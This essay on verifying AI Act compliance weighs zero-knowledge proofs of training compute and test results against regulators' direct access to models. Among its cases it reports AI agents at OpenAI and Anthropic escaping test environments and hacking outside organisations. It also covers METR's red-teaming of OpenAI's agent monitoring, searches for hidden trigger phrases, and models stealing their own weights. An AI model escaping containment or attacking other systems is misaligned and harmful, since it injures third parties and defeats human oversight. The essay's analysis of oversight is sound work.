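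In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) specifies which compute counts towards a model's total, which a proof of compute doesn't settle. The total includes the compute used to produce the starting weights and to generate synthetic training text that isn't public, including text the laboratory discarded. It excludes testing, exploratory research, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from.

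Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. For the training data, it had a 405-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Generating all 5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × parameters × tokens, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over the threshold. The running counter in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would show only the 8 × 10^24 FLOP used for training, and the proof would still be valid.

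Under the guidelines, a provider need only give an estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30%. A laboratory that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25. A proof of the exact operation count would therefore be much more precise than the law requires, and its main use would be to guard against lying.

The Commission's other checks are weak there. It can compare an estimate based on GPU hours with one based on the model's size. But Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and that the comparison can't expose fraud because the provider supplies all the figures. Cloud companies have independent records of their customers' GPU use, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some AI developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

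For the leading laboratories, the exact total probably matters little, because their models are well over the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. The hard questions for these laboratories are how well they test their models and reduce the risks, and the answers are much harder to put into a proof than the total is.

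### Access by order

The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, and order the provider to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that such a request can cover the weights, access to the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

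The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. Like testing inside an enclave, this is meant to keep the provider from seeing the questions. But the Commission can't easily tell from outside whether logging is off. An attestation of the server's software could provide evidence that it is, so a regulator with full legal access may still find one useful.

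In return, the regulation protects confidentiality. Documents that the Commission obtains for its proceedings "shall not be disclosed or made accessible by the Commission" if they contain business secrets. But the Commission can release a secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, though the owner gets at least a week's notice and can object. And if the Commission accuses a company of breaking the rules, a few outside lawyers and technical experts working for that company can normally read the whole file unredacted, including documents from other companies.

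A laboratory might trust the Commission to keep these promises but still worry about the security of the Commission's computers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists theft of the model among the dangers of remote testing, and governments among the likely thieves. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site but consider this unfeasible for now.

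Article 92 gives laboratories a reason to offer proofs voluntarily. When the Commission is checking whether a provider complies with the Act, it may evaluate the model only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. A convincing proof could make that information sufficient and spare the laboratory an evaluation. The condition doesn't apply when the Commission is investigating systemic risks, so it could then evaluate the model despite a proof.

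### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. In summer 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission sent questions in October, and its spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies.

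The Commission wanted to know what had happened and whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Answering that requires records of the incidents and somebody who can ask follow-up questions. Proofs about training compute, test scores and customer safeguards wouldn't have helped much. Both companies could have proved that their models scored well on a safety test and that a filter checked every customer's request, but neither proof would have covered the internal testing during which the agents escaped.

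Access doesn't settle whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on the question. The Commission's guidelines treat cyberattacks related to a model, and a model's theft of its own weights, as serious incidents that providers must report. But guidelines can't override an exemption in the Act, so a court may have to decide.

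### Weaker powers in the United States

American regulators can demand much less access, so they have less to give up in exchange for a proof. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state. The law also bans materially false statements about those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is broadly similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law, as signed, lets officials order a developer to hand over a model for testing.

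At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before those standards exist. If the companies choose what the auditors examine, the audits may resemble the agreed-upon procedures that accountants carried out for cryptocurrency exchanges.

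The US government is also working on the technology. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the double-blind test of Gemini. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces that the two organizations will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. The research will feed into voluntary standards, so no company is obliged to take part.

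Without a proof, American states often have only the company's own report to rely on. So do many smaller countries, which have little leverage over a foreign laboratory. Both therefore have a stronger reason than the Commission to accept a proof.

### Where each is more useful

Even the Commission can't inspect everything. Suppose it wants to test 30 models every month, or 360 tests a year. If each test takes a team two weeks, the Commission would need about 14 teams. With a protocol like Liang and colleagues', checking a proof takes under half a second per test sequence. At 500 sequences per test, one computer could check a year's proofs in about a day. The laboratories would bear most of the cost, since they would have to produce the proofs.

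Proofs also expose less, because a laboratory can send the same proof to regulators in Brussels, Brasília and Delhi without giving any of them the model. The regulators would have to agree on the test and on who chose the random challenges.

The best argument for access is that auditors can ask questions nobody wrote down beforehand. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began. Even a valid proof that the monitor worked correctly on everything it received would have missed this.

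Looking inside the model can also raise new questions. Tlaie and Farrell compare tests that use only a model's answers to biology without a microscope. An evaluator with deeper access can look for a hidden trigger phrase by measuring how strongly each part of the input affects the output. If something looks odd, she can alter the model's internal activations and see what changes. She couldn't have included this second experiment in an agreed statement, because she thought of it only after seeing the first result.

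Proofs are probably best used for numerical claims that need frequent checking, and inspectors for everything else. An enclave can reduce the conflict between the two approaches by letting inspectors experiment on a model without copying its weights.

### Turning a legal duty into a proof

Radoslavov's *ZKAP*, a lawyer's proposal for checking compliance with the AI Act, would translate measurable requirements into the constraints of a zero-knowledge proof and leave concepts such as "reasonableness" and "proportionality" to people. This excludes some of the Act's most important duties, because a laboratory can prove that a training-compute figure is below 10^25 operations but not that it has done enough to mitigate a systemic risk. The proposal has no working prototype, and Radoslavov has filed for patents on the design, which could complicate its use as a public standard.

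ZKMLOps, the framework in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, has working software. Its example is an imaginary bank that must show an auditing firm that its credit scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model.

1. The auditor sends a request. The bank's engineers record the purpose of the audit, the part of the system it concerns, and the proof system they will use.
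2. The software converts the model into constraints. The bank publishes a single hash that covers both the constraints and the rounded weights, which stay secret.
3. A Merkle root commits to a set of test applicants that the regulator has approved.
4. The bank proves that the committed model gave a certain score to an applicant from that set.
5. The auditor checks the proof and records the result as compliant or non-compliant.

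For a small network with 7,800 weights, designed for public German credit records, the proof took 0.74 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. Scoring an applicant without a proof takes about seven millionths of a second, so proving took roughly 110,000 times as long. The extra time hardly matters in an occasional audit. The largest model in the tests had 3.5 million weights and its proof took about eight seconds, but Llama 3.1 is more than 100,000 times as large.

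If a bank makes too many decisions to prove them all, it could prove a random sample, but at a low sampling rate the sample may be empty. In the paper's test, the software sampled one request in 1,000 across three streams of 300 requests, which leaves about a 41% chance of selecting none. It almost certainly produced no proofs, because the reported average computation for the small network was lower than for scoring applicants without proofs. A regulator would need to set a minimum number of proofs as well as a percentage.

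ZKMLOps proves that the committed model produced a score. The bank's regulator would also want to know whether the model is accurate, whether it treats applicants fairly, and whether the bank uses the same model for real customers. The paper calls this last problem the "deployment integrity gap" and recommends attestation or signed records to close it.

Another weakness is that the bank supplies the verification key, a file that determines which statement the auditor's software checks. If the auditor accepts the key without checking it, the bank could send a valid proof about the wrong program. The auditor should generate the key from constraints it has read, or have someone it trusts do so.

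### What legal acceptance would need

Regulators and laboratories would have to agree on the exact statement to be proved, and EU law already has a way to do this. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A standard for compute could specify that the proof must cover the starting weights and discarded synthetic text, and state how the laboratory shows that it has declared every run. Until such a standard exists, a laboratory can offer a proof as an "alternative adequate means" of showing compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to accept it.

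The software that checks proofs also needs a standard, which should specify who compiles the checker, who chooses the random challenges, what happens to old proofs when someone finds a flaw, and how long the evidence must last. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can fine a provider up to five years after a violation, and investigative steps can extend this to ten years, or longer if the case goes to court. Laboratories should therefore keep the committed weights and test files for at least that long. ZKMLOps uses a proof system that a large quantum computer could break, on the grounds that audit evidence is only relevant for five to ten years. A public log of proofs, like the one for attestations, would stop anyone who later acquired such a computer from backdating a forgery.

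A proof will still pass if a laboratory leaves a training run out of its files, so someone also has to be liable for false inputs. The EU's fines for misleading information could cover this, but the rules should state that a valid proof is no defence if the laboratory knew its inputs were incomplete. A senior executive could sign a statement that nothing is missing, as the heads of US stablecoin companies must do for their reserve reports.

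When a proof fails, the regulator needs the right to inspect so that it can tell cheating from a software bug or a faulty GPU. The Commission can use its existing powers for this. It should also keep the right to inspect even when every proof has passed, because a proof covers only what is in its statement. In the United States, auditors hired under the Accord will probably have only the access their contracts give them, so a right to inspect would have to be in those contracts from the start.
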